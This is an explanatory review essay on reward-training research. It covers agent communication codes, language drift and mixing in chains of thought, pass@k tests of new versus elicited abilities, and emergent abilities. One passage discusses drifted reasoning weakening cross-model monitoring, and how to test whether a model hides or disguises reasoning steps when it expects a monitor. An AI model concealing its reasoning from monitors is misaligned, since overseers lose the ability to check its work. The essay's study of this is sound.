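To check that the messages mattered, the researchers trained other agents without them and tested all the agents on games where both items had high scores, so that neither agent could guess from its own item's score which was better. Agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time. Those without messages succeeded 40% of the time if they couldn't see each other and 60% if they could, probably because an agent's movements revealed what it knew.

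### Is there a threshold at three agents?

Kaszyński reports another large change between two agents and three. The agents watched simulated videos of balls sliding down a ramp and bouncing, with five levels of friction and five of bounciness. A receiver got messages about two balls and had to say which had more friction and which was bouncier. Every agent sent two symbols from a set of five. In larger teams, several agents each saw a different part of a ball's video.

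With two agents, 43 of 80 runs produced a compositional code, whereas with three agents all 20 did, and with four all 80 did. Accuracy on combinations missing from training rose from 79.3% in the compositional two-agent runs to 98.3% with four agents. Other settings gave less tidy results:

| Task and source of visual features | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, small image model | 43 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 |
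| Ramp, video model | 10 of 20 | not run | 20 of 20 |
| Collision, small image model | 9 of 20 | not run | 20 of 20 |
| Collision, video model | 10 of 20 | not run | 20 of 20 |
| Collision, larger image model | not run | not run | 13 of 20 |
| Real video of falling objects | 3 of 10 | not run | 9 of 10 |

More agents clearly help, but three are not always enough, since four agents with features from the larger image model often failed. Only one setting included three agents, and its 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

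It is also unclear whether the number of agents made the difference. Kaszyński tested a single sender with a longer message, found compositional codes in only 7 of 20 runs, and concluded that channel capacity was not the cause. But that sender used four symbols for each ball, while a team of four used eight, so the comparison does not show whether eight symbols from one sender would have been enough.

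The choice of cut-off affects the figures too. Kaszyński counted a code as compositional if it scored above 0.4 for positional disentanglement. Code Y, whose second symbol means nothing by itself, would pass. There is a reason to put the cut-off there, since scores in the two-agent runs fell into two groups with a gap between them. But by Kaszyński's figures the upper group averages only about 0.6, while the four-agent codes averaged 0.999. Two-agent runs therefore succeed less often than four-agent runs, and their successful codes are less compositional.

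These senders did not learn from reward, either. Training used the receiver's errors to calculate how each sender should change its symbols, which gives much more information than a score. The foragers did learn from reward, and the effect of going from two to three agents is easier to explain in their case, but that effect was on whether they shared a code. The same explanation can't apply to Kaszyński's senders, because they never listened to one another.

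### How much like a language?

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues claim that their agents' codes have five features of human language, including displacement, the ability to refer to things that are not present. In a second game, two items appeared at different times, and the agents had to collect them in the order they appeared. The agents could exchange messages only when standing next to each other. A simple classifier predicted from the messages, more often than chance, when and where an item had appeared. The agents were passing on information about the past, but that is much less than having words for "earlier" and "later" that they could use about anything else.

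Kaszyński has stronger evidence that parts of a message can serve a new purpose. A new receiver compared one ball's bounciness with another's friction with 93.8% accuracy, using messages from a sender that had never trained on that question. Erasing either of the two symbols the receiver needed lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while erasing either of the others lowered it by less than 3.

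But another network correctly identified the level of a single ball's property from one message only 23% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The sender had learned to support comparisons because training rewarded only comparisons. In another test, the agents had to identify the category of a photograph. They developed codes for the categories they had trained on, but scored 27.5% on new ones, where guessing would again give 20%.

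People can reuse words they learned for one purpose to ask a question, tell a lie or describe something nobody has seen. The foragers have four symbols and one kind of problem, and a message can earn them a reward only by helping them collect the right item. A person would need a decoder to understand them, because any set of symbols would work equally well as long as all the agents used it in the same way.

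## What does reward do to a language a model already has?

The foragers' symbols had no meaning until training gave them a use. A language model starts reward training with human language, but an outcome reward doesn't require it to keep using that language as people do, so language drift can occur.

### Why the wording is free

Suppose a dog groomer charges $100 and gives new customers 30% off. In one attempt, the model works out a $30 discount and answers $70. In another it calls the $100 the cost of the dog, writes a line in Chinese, and also answers $70. Both attempts get the same reward, so training favours them equally. In symbols, the expected reward on a question x is the probability of the correct answer y:

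π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The sum is over every chain of thought z that the model might write. Training raises the total, regardless of which chains contribute to it.

Strange wording can become more common because it helps the model reach the answer. Wording that doesn't affect whether the model reaches the answer can still change by chance, and nothing corrects the change.

In 2020, before the current reasoning models existed, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman rewarded small language models for success in referential games, and the meanings of words shifted during training. If a sender starts using "dog" for any picture taken outdoors and the receiver learns this new meaning, both still earn their reward.

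### What holds it in place

The strongest restraint on a model developing a private code is probably that nearly everything it writes at first is ordinary prose. Such a code would have to turn up by chance before training could favour it.

GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model can be weak. Suppose an answer by R1-Zero has 1,000 tokens and the new policy makes each about 10% more probable than the reference model does. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* then gives a penalty of about 0.1 points, compared with 1 point for a correct answer. The penalty also doesn't distinguish odd wording from better mathematics, since both make the model differ from its reference. Some trainers omit it, as in the experiment described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026).

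Trainers can also reward readability directly or have the model imitate readable examples. DeepSeek did both after R1-Zero began mixing English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining data. For R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Some came from R1-Zero, and according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), human annotators corrected them. In the reward training that followed, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.

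Under this scheme, a correct answer earns 1.7 points if 70% of its words are in the target language and 2 if all of them are. A wrong answer entirely in that language earns 1. Correctness still matters most, but training now also favors correct answers with more of their words in the target language. The language part of the reward only counts words, so meaningless English would score as well on it as clear English.

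DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly reduced performance, and later papers often cite the result as evidence that mixing languages helps reasoning. The evidence is weak because DeepSeek tested the reward's effect on a model with 7 billion parameters, not on R1, and found comparable results in mathematics and a slight loss in coding.

### Does mixing languages help?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied saved copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find the cause of language mixing. Other researchers had trained the model with GRPO, starting from a small model that had learned to imitate R1. Li and colleagues gave each copy English mathematics problems and compared answers that mixed English and Chinese with answers in one language.

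| Training step | Share of answers that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | no such answers |

If mixed answers score above their group's average, GRPO makes them more likely. The next groups then contain more of them, and the process repeats. The formula for the spread of programs in tool-using models, p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), applies here too, with p as the share of mixed answers. It gives an update of about 0.03 at the start and 0.06 at step 600.

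But at step 1,200 the formula gives a slightly negative update, because answers in one language scored higher, even though mixing later reached 100%. This may be due to chance. The percentages all fit a sample of only 64 answers per copy, which would mean that only nine answers at that step were in one language. Li and colleagues say that mixed answers did better within groups, but they report differences from the average of all answers at each step, so those differences may partly compare answers to different questions.

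A higher score doesn't show that mixing languages caused it, so Li and colleagues also tested the effect of preventing mixing. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen reasoning model that mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems and 0.6% of its answers to the English versions. When they blocked English words in its answers to the Chinese versions, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's university entrance examination. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words may itself harm a model, which makes the gain on the examination questions more striking.

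Li and colleagues also blocked or forced single switches between languages to see whether the final answer changed. On the examination questions, about 76% of switches made no difference, 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 10% did the reverse. Using a probe to predict which switches would help, and allowing or blocking them accordingly, raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the examination questions. These results fit poorly with their description of mixing as a deliberate strategy, because most switches had no effect and harmful ones were almost as common as helpful ones.

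The benefit of mixing languages may come from using a stronger language, rather than from switching between them. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, restricted the scripts that models could use while reasoning. On logic puzzles in Hindi, reasoning in Latin letters raised accuracy by 44% to 115% of its original level, and the native script gave the worst results. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one of them.

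Wang and colleagues also found more mixing in models after they were trained to imitate R1's outputs, so reward isn't the only kind of training that increases mixing. Li and colleagues treat their claim about reward as preliminary because the models they compared also differed in other stages of training. They found less mixing in R1-Zero than in R1, contrary to DeepSeek's account, perhaps because they always took each model's most probable next token.

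### Gradual mixing and a sudden switch

In DeepSeek's test, language consistency declined gradually when the model wasn't rewarded for it. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a much more abrupt change in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on school arithmetic problems translated into Ukrainian. English replaced Ukrainian in the model's reasoning between about steps 100 and 250. Over the whole run, the share of Ukrainian words fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%.

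The same feedback can produce both patterns. English attempts succeeded more often, so training made them more common. This change is fastest when the two languages are equally common, because p(1 − p) is largest then, and a large difference in success makes it faster still. When the same model trained in Chinese or Japanese, it kept over 94% of its words in those languages, perhaps because it already reasoned well in them.

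Harder problems can also trigger the switch to English. After 2,000 training steps on easy Korean problems, 94% of the words Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct used were still Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%. They attribute the higher accuracy that came with such switches to the model's use of its stronger English reasoning, not to better reasoning in the original language.

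A consistency reward almost completely prevented the switch in the Ukrainian run but modestly reduced accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that a model trained without such a reward became more accurate but answered every question in English. However, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites a small model whose consistency fell to zero under an accuracy reward and recovered, with no loss of accuracy, when its trainers added a consistency term.

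### When the language stays English but changes

Changing languages may not count as drift at all, since bilingual people do it too. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied changes within English. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) They define drift as the distance between the model's distribution of texts, π, and the human one, P:

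LD(π) = E[ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

The average E is over questions x, and the sum is over every combination of reasoning z and answer y. Suppose people write each of two good solutions half the time. A model that does the same has a drift of 0. If it writes the first solution 90% of the time, its drift is 0.51, and at 99.9% it is 2.76. If it never writes the second, its drift is infinite, even though everything it writes is ordinary prose. The definition therefore counts both lost variety and strange wording as drift.

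Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome reward sets no limit on drift. They imagine a series of models, each more likely than the last to write the least human-like text possible and then the right answer. Reward never falls along this series, while drift grows without limit. Training on examples does limit drift, because a model that fits the examples at least as well as it did at the start can't make them arbitrarily improbable. But the proof doesn't show that real reward training would lead models to write such text, and Sullivan and Koller say that reward permits drift but doesn't itself cause it.

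They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and infer that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof is too weak to support that inference, because the best possible model never gives a wrong answer while people sometimes do, and this difference alone makes its drift infinite. If people get 5% of answers wrong, a model that errs once in a million questions has more drift than one that errs once in a thousand, even if both word their reasoning the same way.

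Sullivan and Koller recognise that the answers alone can produce the drift. They reply that if a model wrote typical human reasoning and then the right answer to problems people usually get wrong, it would have changed what the reasoning means. But the model could instead write, in plain English, correct reasoning that few people would think of.

### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

Their experiments test a narrower idea, that wording drifts when a model has to find new behaviour instead of strengthening what it already does. They trained three base models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, either by reward or by imitation of written solutions, and ran each combination five times. The problems were "novel" only in the sense that two of the models could hardly solve them.

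To measure readability, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from its beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then predicted its final answer without seeing the question. A prediction counted if it matched the first model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In the table, a negative gap means that reasoning from reward training was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation.

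| Base model | Accuracy before training | After reward | After imitation | Readability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The accuracies before training count a correct answer even if the model then wrote another question, as untrained models often did. Much of what Qwen learned from reward was to stop after answering. The gaps hardly changed when Sullivan and Koller compared copies with similar accuracy.

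The drifted text is odd but understandable. A reward-trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" in the grooming problem. In another problem, where one person has 2 fewer jewels than someone with 25, the model wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Both final answers were correct.

Llama and Gemma runs that differed only in their random seed were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reward training than after imitation. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run changed in a different way, which would make it harder to use one model to monitor another.

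These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show how far reward changed the wording. Imitation taught the models to write like the people who wrote the solutions, which may have made the models' reasoning easier to follow. Qwen's result is some evidence against this explanation, though Qwen may already have written in that style. Readability scores for the untrained models would separate the effect of imitation from that of reward. The experiment also used only one set of problems and no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen differs from the other models in more than its familiarity with arithmetic. Sullivan and Koller measured readability only in selected copies, so their results can't show whether the drift was gradual.

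### Strange, useless or hidden?

Text that people find hard to read may still help the model. Sullivan and Koller replaced each chain of thought with one of similar length from another question, and the model's probability of giving its original answer fell in every run, so the models were using what they wrote. But the replacement changed the numbers as well as the phrasing, so the odd phrasing may have had no effect. Rewriting the reasoning in ordinary English with the same numbers would test whether the phrasing matters.

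Much stranger text appears in larger models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce fragments of GPT-5's reasoning, such as "Ear illusions", from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They also cite a 2025 paper by Jose, who found that removing illegible passages from the reasoning considerably reduced performance. Readable reasoning may also have little effect on a model's answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers is not enough to make the written reasoning influence them.

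To conceal its reasoning, a model must word it so that a reader will miss something, whereas drift requires only a reward that ignores wording. These experiments did not reward the models for misleading a reader, and Sullivan and Koller did not test for concealment. To detect it, an experimenter could tell a model that a monitor will read its reasoning on some problems but not on others, then check whether the model omits or disguises steps when it expects a reader that it writes plainly when it does not.

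## Does reward create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

After reward training, a language model often solves problems that it failed before. It may have learned something new, or it may already have been able to solve them but usually failed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment" raised the same question about the habit of reconsidering. Since 2025, researchers have investigated the question mainly by giving the base model many more attempts at the same problems.

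### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of its attempts and the second in 1%. After reward training, it solves the first in 90% but the second in only 0.1%.

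| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 55% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks more than four times as good. With 100 attempts, the base model is well ahead because it still has a fair chance of solving the second problem. If a base model catches up like this on a real test, it could already write correct solutions, so reward wasn't needed to create them. Training only elicited some of these solutions by making them more frequent.

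In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. For mathematics, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with copies that other researchers had trained by GRPO. For programming and pictures, they started from models that already had some further training, because reward training on a pure base model is less stable for those tasks. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

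The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. An overall score doesn't show whether the trained model solved problems that the base model missed, so Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each model had solved. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

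The test can also detect new abilities. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each had. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one, but not through current reward training.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested copies from different points in training.

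| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in the success rate with one attempt came in the first 150 steps, when the success rate with 256 attempts had fallen very little. Yue and colleagues trained models with six methods, and all of them slightly beat the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. The losses came later, and by step 450 the model had gone through its training problems about 29 times, so some of the loss may come from training too long on a small set.

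Some of the more recent evidence of the crossover is weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reward training raised Qwen3-14B's score with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reward does not expand what a model can do. Those last two scores would fit a test of 30 problems, in which case the decline is one problem.

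### What the test can miss

A model may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems, leaving aside an ambiguous case, and the trained model to four of six. They found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

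However, even a careful reader can miss a lucky answer. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, about how many residents of a town own four things, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The method is right, but the model reaches the correct answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel.

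The number of attempts also matters. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, we can be fairly confident only that its success rate is below about 2.3%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to define being unable to solve a problem. The rate is never exactly zero, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof. We can therefore ask only whether a base model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts.

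Succeeding once in a thousand attempts is also a different ability from succeeding reliably. A model that rarely succeeds may still be useful if a computer can check its answers, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. Without such a check, the one right answer is hard to find among 999 wrong ones. In a long task, where each step builds on the last, the model may not get another attempt at a step. So reward can greatly change what people can do with a model even if it adds nothing by the pass@k test.

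Yue and colleagues also looked for evidence in the wording of the answers by measuring perplexity, which is low when a text is easy for a model to predict. For the base model, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable as its own most typical ones. But they used only two problems, and because perplexity averages over every token, it could miss a rare idea in an otherwise ordinary solution. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a thousand, it raises the perplexity by less than 1% compared with a token the model was certain of.

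### A puzzle the model couldn't solve

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged reward training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains don't settle whether the model learned new abilities, because average scores can also rise when a model uses its existing abilities more consistently.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, therefore looked for problems that the original model never solved. Their collection of programming problems, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the model must write a program that accepts some strips and rejects others. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language and the puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

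In HAS, the family of puzzles they studied most, the program must accept a strip if it contains a given pattern of colours. The main instruction removes the front piece of the strip and jumps to another instruction depending on the piece's colour. To find red followed by blue, a program needs two of these instructions. The first repeats until it removes a red piece, then jumps to the second. The second accepts the strip if the next piece is blue, and repeats if it is red, since blue might follow that one. For a pattern such as green-green-red-blue-blue, the program has to keep track of how much it has matched and where to resume when a match fails.

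Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Sun and colleagues first trained it with an outcome reward of 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles. Since they all failed, GRPO had no successes to compare with the failures, and the model did not improve.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, equal to the share of tests that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while still producing almost no fully correct programs. They switched back to the outcome reward, and for about 450 more steps fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Success across the problem family then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this jump grokking, a term for sudden success after long apparent failure.

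The jump depended on the partial-credit stage. The outcome reward, given only for complete success, had achieved nothing with the original model, but after partial credit the model occasionally wrote a correct program. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, the 768 programs from one step would include a correct one about half the time, and GRPO could then reinforce it. DELTA therefore shows that reward can take a model from no observed successes to near-perfect performance when training starts with partial credit.

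Training on related puzzles could replace partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of the model on some simple exercises and then on REGEX, a family that also involves matching patterns, and it went on to master HAS. Another copy, trained on COMPR instead of REGEX, made little progress on HAS. In COMPR, the colours stand for the digits of a binary number. Both copies got extra practice, on families that were about equally difficult, so the model probably needed practice in something close to the missing skill. Partial credit didn't always work either. On a harder family, PREPEND, the model passed a few more tests but never wrote a complete solution.

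If the original model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, which would put its average success rate below about 0.02%. But the trained model's programs resemble finite-state machines, a standard computer science topic that was very likely in its earlier training data. The model may have learned from reward to apply a familiar method in an unfamiliar language. One could test this by asking the original model to solve the same puzzles in Python. If it succeeded, the training would have taught it the language and the restrictions more than the method.

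### Where the skill stopped working

Sun and colleagues used a different task, writing programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon, to test how far such skills transfer. They trained the model on six kinds of basic scene, including rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity. The model sometimes succeeded on these before training, so the outcome reward was enough for it to learn, and its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

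| Test after training | Share of programs fully correct |
|---|---|
| New basic scenes | 70–85% |
| Easy variants | 50–75% |
| Medium variants | 15–50% |
| Hard variants | under 10% |
| Two kinds of scene combined, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70% |
| Specially arranged repeating motion | near zero |

The most impressive result is on the combined scenes, which the model had never practised and had hardly ever solved before training. The clearest failure is on the repeating motions, where the polygon turns by exactly one side (60 degrees for a hexagon) while the ball crosses it, so the ball bounces back and forth in a regular cycle. A fully correct simulator should handle these too, so the model had apparently learned to write programs that worked for typical motion, but not a general method that would cover every case.

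### How better steps make a new combination reachable

A long solution seldom succeeds until each step is reliable, because the chances of getting independent steps right multiply. Wang and colleagues use this to explain how a model can solve combinations it has never practised. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of its attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, it solves the problem in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of its attempts. That is about 70 times as often, although each step is only a little more than twice as reliable.

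To test this, they invented calculations that no model could have memorised. In one, the model adds groups of letters position by position, counting A as 0, so that ABC and BCD give BDF. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, for 100 training steps, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least an eighth of the time afterwards, and its average success rate on those newly solved problems was about 60%. The models' accuracy on individual operations also predicted their accuracy on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

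Wang and colleagues call this a new ability, but by their own calculations, it might count as an existing one under a stricter test. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for AIME, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well. Reward training raises the average score, so it can weaken an ability that few problems need. Such losses could also produce the crossover that Yue and colleagues found, with the model solving some problems almost every time but losing the ability to solve others.

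### Does a model have to practise combining skills?

The multiplication assumes that the model can carry a result from one step to the next. It is less clear whether reward can teach it to do this. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), Yuan and colleagues showed in 2025 that reward can teach a model to compose skills it already has. For example, a model that can compute f(x) and g(x) can learn to compute f(g(x)).

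*Select and Improve* itself found a more limited effect. Its experiments used chains of calculations in which later parts depended on earlier results. Reward training on problems with three to five parts greatly improved the model's results if the model had first imitated worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the same reward training gave no improvement, even though the model could already do each part.

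This seems to conflict with the success of Wang and colleagues, whose reward training included no combined problems. But their general-purpose models had probably learned from other text how to work through multi-step calculations, and needed only to make fewer mistakes. A model that has never learned to link the parts may fail no matter how accurately it does each one.

Practice on simple combinations helps with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs, instead of the original problems alone, raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% in a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved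 the separate skills, but training on the separate skills might not be enough for the combined tasks.

Some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reward training but nearly always failed when a problem required both. Sun and colleagues think the skills in their bouncing-ball tasks were easier to combine because code for a moving box and code for gravity can simply go into the same program, while a mathematical problem may need an idea that links the two skills.

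Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied how the structure of a combination affects learning. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reward training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and write expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as 9 − (8 − (5 − 2)). Both examples have three operations, so counting steps would not reveal this difference. Perhaps right-nested expressions are harder because a model writes from left to right, and so must write "9 −" before it has worked out what to subtract.

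### Looking for the new ability inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues examined what changes inside a model during reward training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into simpler patterns, many with a recognisable meaning. They applied the same autoencoder to every saved copy of the model, which let them follow each pattern through training.

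In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change involved about ten patterns, mainly in the last layers. The patterns that grew stronger marked arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that weakened included patterns for the objects and units in a problem. A simple explanation is that the model earned a reward only if it put the correct answer inside a specified marker. Du and colleagues therefore scored the answers both with and without this requirement.

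| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Before reward training, with the patterns strengthened artificially | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| After reward training | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Most of the apparent gain came from putting answers where the checker looked for them, and strengthening patterns already in the original model was enough to reproduce the gain. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 120 problems, which is too small for the differences in the last column to mean much.

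Du and colleagues found 29 school arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. When they let the original model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. This supports the view that reward brings out existing abilities, but the original model already solved these problems in 23.5% of its attempts on average. They counted as failures only because its single most probable answer was wrong. We can't infer from them what reward does for problems that a model solves once in ten thousand attempts.

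Worked examples in the prompt can also show how much a model already knows, because they don't change its weights. In Du and colleagues' tests, such examples raised accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic set, from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% that reward training achieved without them. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reward training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting Qwen3's answer with a single word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reward training.

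In a separate run, Du and colleagues trained for 2,000 more steps, and the share of answers that were correct in any format rose from 30.0% before reward training to 40.8%. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. If the sample was again 120 problems, the gain is 13 more correct answers, so chance may account for part of it. They also didn't report whether the original model could have solved those problems in 64 attempts, so the gain could still count as elicitation under the pass@k test.

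Du and colleagues also identified patterns that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. But strengthening them in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that reward training had added. The patterns stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded in the original model. Reward may therefore have taught the model to sustain a calculation it could already begin, which is hard to classify as either a new ability or an old one.

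### What counts as new

Yue and colleagues count an ability as new only if the base model can't produce a correct solution in a large but realistic number of attempts. Wang and colleagues take 128 failures as evidence that the model lacks an ability, and count the ability as acquired when the model succeeds at least an eighth of the time. Sun and colleagues start from 128 failures too, but also ask whether the skill carries over to different problems. Du and colleagues ask whether training adds patterns to the model's activity or changes the strength of existing ones.

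Many of these claims are therefore compatible. Reward can make a model more reliable at steps it can already do, as the elicitation side holds, and so let it solve long problems that it almost never solved before, as Wang and colleagues hold. It can also make a model much better at solving problems in one attempt while reducing the number it can solve in a thousand attempts.

The main disagreement is over whether the base model limits what reward can teach. I think DELTA is good evidence against a fixed limit, at least if 128 attempts are enough to find such a limit. But Yue and colleagues confined their conclusion to current methods and suggested that better exploration might change it. The partial credit in DELTA improved exploration by rewarding programs that made progress towards a solution before the model could write one.

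*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems the model fails in every one of many attempts and gives it guidance from a teacher on a few of them. Once some attempts succeed, ordinary reward training takes over. The model's score at 256 attempts improves more consistently than under reward alone. The model ends up solving problems it could not solve before, but the first idea of how to solve them came from the teacher.

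## Are sudden jumps in ability real or made by the measurement?

In DELTA, Sun and colleagues counted a program as a success only if it passed every test. Such a score can jump from near zero to near 100% while the model improves steadily, so before we explain a jump we need to know how much of it comes from the scoring. Researchers have debated this mostly for language models of different sizes that were trained to predict text, without reward.

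### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. GPT-3 never beat chance on a test of word meanings, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

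If such abilities appear without warning, nobody can predict what a larger model will do by testing smaller ones. But the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. LaMDA, another Google model, needed 68 billion parameters to do the arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds.

### How a scoring rule can make a jump

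In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes are independent. Then

chance of a fully correct answer = pᴸ

average number of wrong steps = L(1 − p)

For a task with 30 steps, this gives:

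| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right | Chance of getting all 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
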